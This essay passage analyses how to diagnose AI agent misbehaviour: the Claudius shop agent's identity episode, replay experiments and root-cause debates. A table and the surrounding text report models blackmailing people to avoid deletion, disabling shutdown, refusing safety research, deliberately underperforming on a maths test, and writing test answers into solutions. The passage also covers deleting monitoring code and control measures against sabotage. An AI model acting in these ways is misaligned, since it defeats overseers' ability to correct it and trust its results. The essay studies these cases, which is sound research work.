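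An earlier dispute shows both good and bad ways to test whether the date given to a model affects its output. In December 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some suspected that it had learned from people to work less in December. OpenAI said that the change was not intentional and that "model behavior can be unpredictable", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* The developer Rob Lynch, whose results Willison quotes, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with one in December. The average response length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a highly significant difference by his test. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the test was invalid because the lengths were not normally distributed. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo found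 no significant difference using another test.

With samples that large, an unusual distribution would rarely produce such a strong result by itself, so collecting fresh samples would have been more useful than arguing about the test. A bigger weakness was that the design compared only two months, when almost any small change to a prompt might alter reply length by 5%. Showing that December is special would require testing all twelve months.

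For Claudius, an investigator should likewise replace 1 April with several other dates throughout the saved contexts. Replays from before the message about Sarah would test whether the date started the episode, and replays from the next morning would test whether the date ended it. Putting 1 April into contexts from quiet days would show whether the date alone is enough to cause such an episode. These tests require the timestamps exactly as the model received them.

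**Errors in the notes.** The one false note that Anthropic describes, about the meeting with security, appeared at the end of the episode, as the model recovered. An older false note may have helped to start the episode, but none is public. *ContextEcho* (2026) offers a suitable way to investigate. It takes snapshots of a long coding session at 12 points and asks the model the same 25 questions at each. In a session of 1,242 turns, the model named Python when asked about a preference, but it said it had none when filler replaced the session. Such drift was common across the 23 models studied, often began early, and persisted after compaction replaced the original messages.

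An investigator could give the agent Claudius's notes from 30 March, without the conversation, to a fresh copy of the agent and ask it who had signed the contract with Andon Labs. If it claimed to have signed in person, the notes would be enough to produce the claim, and deleting entries and asking again would show which ones mattered. This test requires every dated version of the notes and a log of which ones Claudius opened.

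Chance played some part in every reply, because replies are sampled. If such episodes happen independently at a steady rate, one in a month is compatible with anything from one every three years to one every five or six days. To estimate how much chance contributed, an investigator would have to replay many ordinary days as well as 31 March. If claims to be human were equally rare in all the replays, the episode was probably a rare draw with no special trigger. If the model seldom mentioned Sarah but usually made the other claims once it had, chance produced the first step and the context produced most of the rest. These replays require contexts from uneventful days, which a company has little reason to keep.

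A chance invention, a quarrel, the mention of a home office in the instructions and a convenient date could all have contributed, and the published record doesn't show which of them did.

### Why good tools may not settle it

A model's action can be consistent with several motives. On 1 April, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic describes it as alarmed by the confusion about its identity, but it might have written the same emails if it was defending its story, asking for help or writing what an offended shopkeeper would write. The actual motive may also be one that a human investigator wouldn't think of. When Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results, Anthropic eventually concluded that it had mistaken the real ones for an attack on its instructions.

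Causes can also combine so that there is no correct way to divide the effect between them, even when each is a demonstrated trigger. Suppose Claudius would claim to be human in 1% of replays with neither the quarrel nor the home office, 5% with only one of them and 60% with both. Removing either one from the replays with both lowers the rate by 55 points. The two reductions add up to 110 points, although together the two causes raised the rate by only 59.

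A small random event early in a run can determine what follows. Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a number-guessing task in which it could cheat by opening a file, and it did so in 6 of 99 runs. When they had the model continue from the first paragraph of reasoning in one of those six runs, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. The prompt had not changed, so studying the prompt alone could not have shown which run would go wrong.

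There may not be a single motive to find, either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that a model may be "split-brained", with one part of its computation driving an action while another represents disapproval of it. In the same guessing task, an older model, Kimi K2 Thinking, called opening the file legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own run, but never when asked about the run as an outsider. It is hard to tell which answer was its real view. The post deals with this by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many contexts, so one day of strange behaviour in one shop can't establish a motive.

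### Is a root cause the right thing to ask for?

Some engineers think searching for a root cause is a mistake. In *The Postmortem With No Root Cause*, Pan imagines an agent that wrongly tells a customer a refund has been approved. When engineers replay the case, the agent gets it right nine times out of ten. If they keep asking why it failed, they eventually conclude that the model sampled a bad token, which is true but suggests no fix. Pan cites the safety researcher Richard Cook, who argued long before language models that accidents in complex systems have several contributors and no isolated cause.

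Pan would have the engineers ask how the system made the wrong answer likely. Perhaps the customer's record was ambiguous, and the instructions left out that the agent couldn't approve refunds. The engineers can change both, then report that the failure rate in ambiguous cases fell from, say, 4% to 0.3%. Lowering the failure rate is a better goal than finding a single root cause when an agent's behaviour depends on thousands of earlier tokens.

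But failures that occur at random can still have causes. If clarifying the record cut the failure rate from 4% to 0.3%, ambiguity accounted for more than nine in ten of those failures, and most people would call it the cause. Testing each version about 250 times would usually detect a difference that large. Pan argues well against insisting on one cause, but less convincingly against looking for causes.

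Experiments also find a decisive factor more often than a pessimist would expect. CHIVE started with 4,714 prompts and kept 1,408 investigations of Gemma-3-27B whose explanations a judge model rated as well supported. The judge checked whether the yes-or-no question captured the behaviour, whether each edit matched its description, and whether the experiments isolated the supposed cause. Some of the causes were very simple. For example, one model helped an employee get around a safety review because its system prompt told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

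These successes come from easier cases. CHIVE selects frequent behaviours in short contexts, and Karvonen and colleagues found that more capable models showed fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Aditya and Gerson similarly could sometimes find a simple decisive factor in their own cases, but found complex settings much harder.

A company often has to act before anyone has an explanation, and it can be right to do so. If an agent must never promise to deliver in person, software can check its outgoing messages for such promises, whatever causes them. In the second phase of the shop, Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering, was among its most useful changes, and this didn't require knowing why the model had been so optimistic about delivery times.

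The success of a fix can also be measured without an explanation. If identity crises had continued at an average of one a month, there would have been only about a 5% chance of going three months without one, so a quiet period that long would suggest that something had helped. If the company had made several changes, though, it would not know which had helped and which it could safely undo. And a filter for promises of delivery would not stop the same disposition from leading the agent to sign a lease.

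### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Some fixes work only if the diagnosis is right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical case in which a model deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval may be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs much more expensive protection.

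To show that confusion is a serious possibility, the post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a less alarming explanation:

| Behaviour | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results when the real ones defamed Anthropic | It took the real ones for an attack that training had taught it to ignore |
| Claude 4.5 models refused to help with some safety research | They may have taken the requests for attempts to misuse them |
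| Claude Mythos Preview used methods that its users would not have endorsed | It was too eager to finish their tasks |
| Models blackmailed people who were about to delete them | The prompt told them to consider their ability to pursue their goals |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in tests | It often treated them as puzzles or as simulations without consequences |
| Models disabled a shutdown mechanism | Their instructions conflicted |
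| Gemini models took a harmful action that they knew a test was looking for | They seemed to be playing along with the test |
| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool | The tool was broken, and the instructions did not cover that case |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to test problems into its solution | It used poor judgement, and stopped when it had to assess this risk after each turn |
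| DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test | It read a document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction |

We can't tell from the list how often alarming behaviour is harmless, because the cases were chosen to illustrate benign explanations. Some of those explanations are also weaker than others. The post calls an action a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent. Excessive eagerness could be either. Kimi might have stopped because writing the assessment made it notice the problem, or because it already knew about the problem and now had to state it in writing.

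Investigators can also accept a benign explanation too soon, because an edit that removes a behaviour can make the explanation look complete when it is not. Aditya and Gerson found that two ways of clarifying the instructions nearly eliminated R1's deliberate failures on the maths test, and they got a similar result with OpenAI's o3. They concluded that confusion explained almost all of the behaviour in both models. A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. In that study's version of the test, o3 did badly on purpose when a high score would stop its deployment or lead to the removal of its knowledge, but not when the consequences were unrelated. The same pattern appeared in many versions without the sentence about deployment that might have confused it. One of the authors accepted that this answered an important objection and that their conclusion about o3 had been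 too strong.

A false alarm may lead a company to give up a useful model or spend months on unnecessary protection, and according to the post, sensational claims make people less likely to believe a real case later. But a company doesn't need to be sure of sabotage before it acts. Suppose a filter costs 1 unit and stops only accidents, strict protection costs 50 and stops both accidents and sabotage, and successful sabotage costs 10,000. Strict protection is then cheaper on average if the probability of sabotage exceeds about 0.5%. With costs like these, a company should start with strict protection and relax it only when evidence for confusion brings the probability of sabotage below that level.
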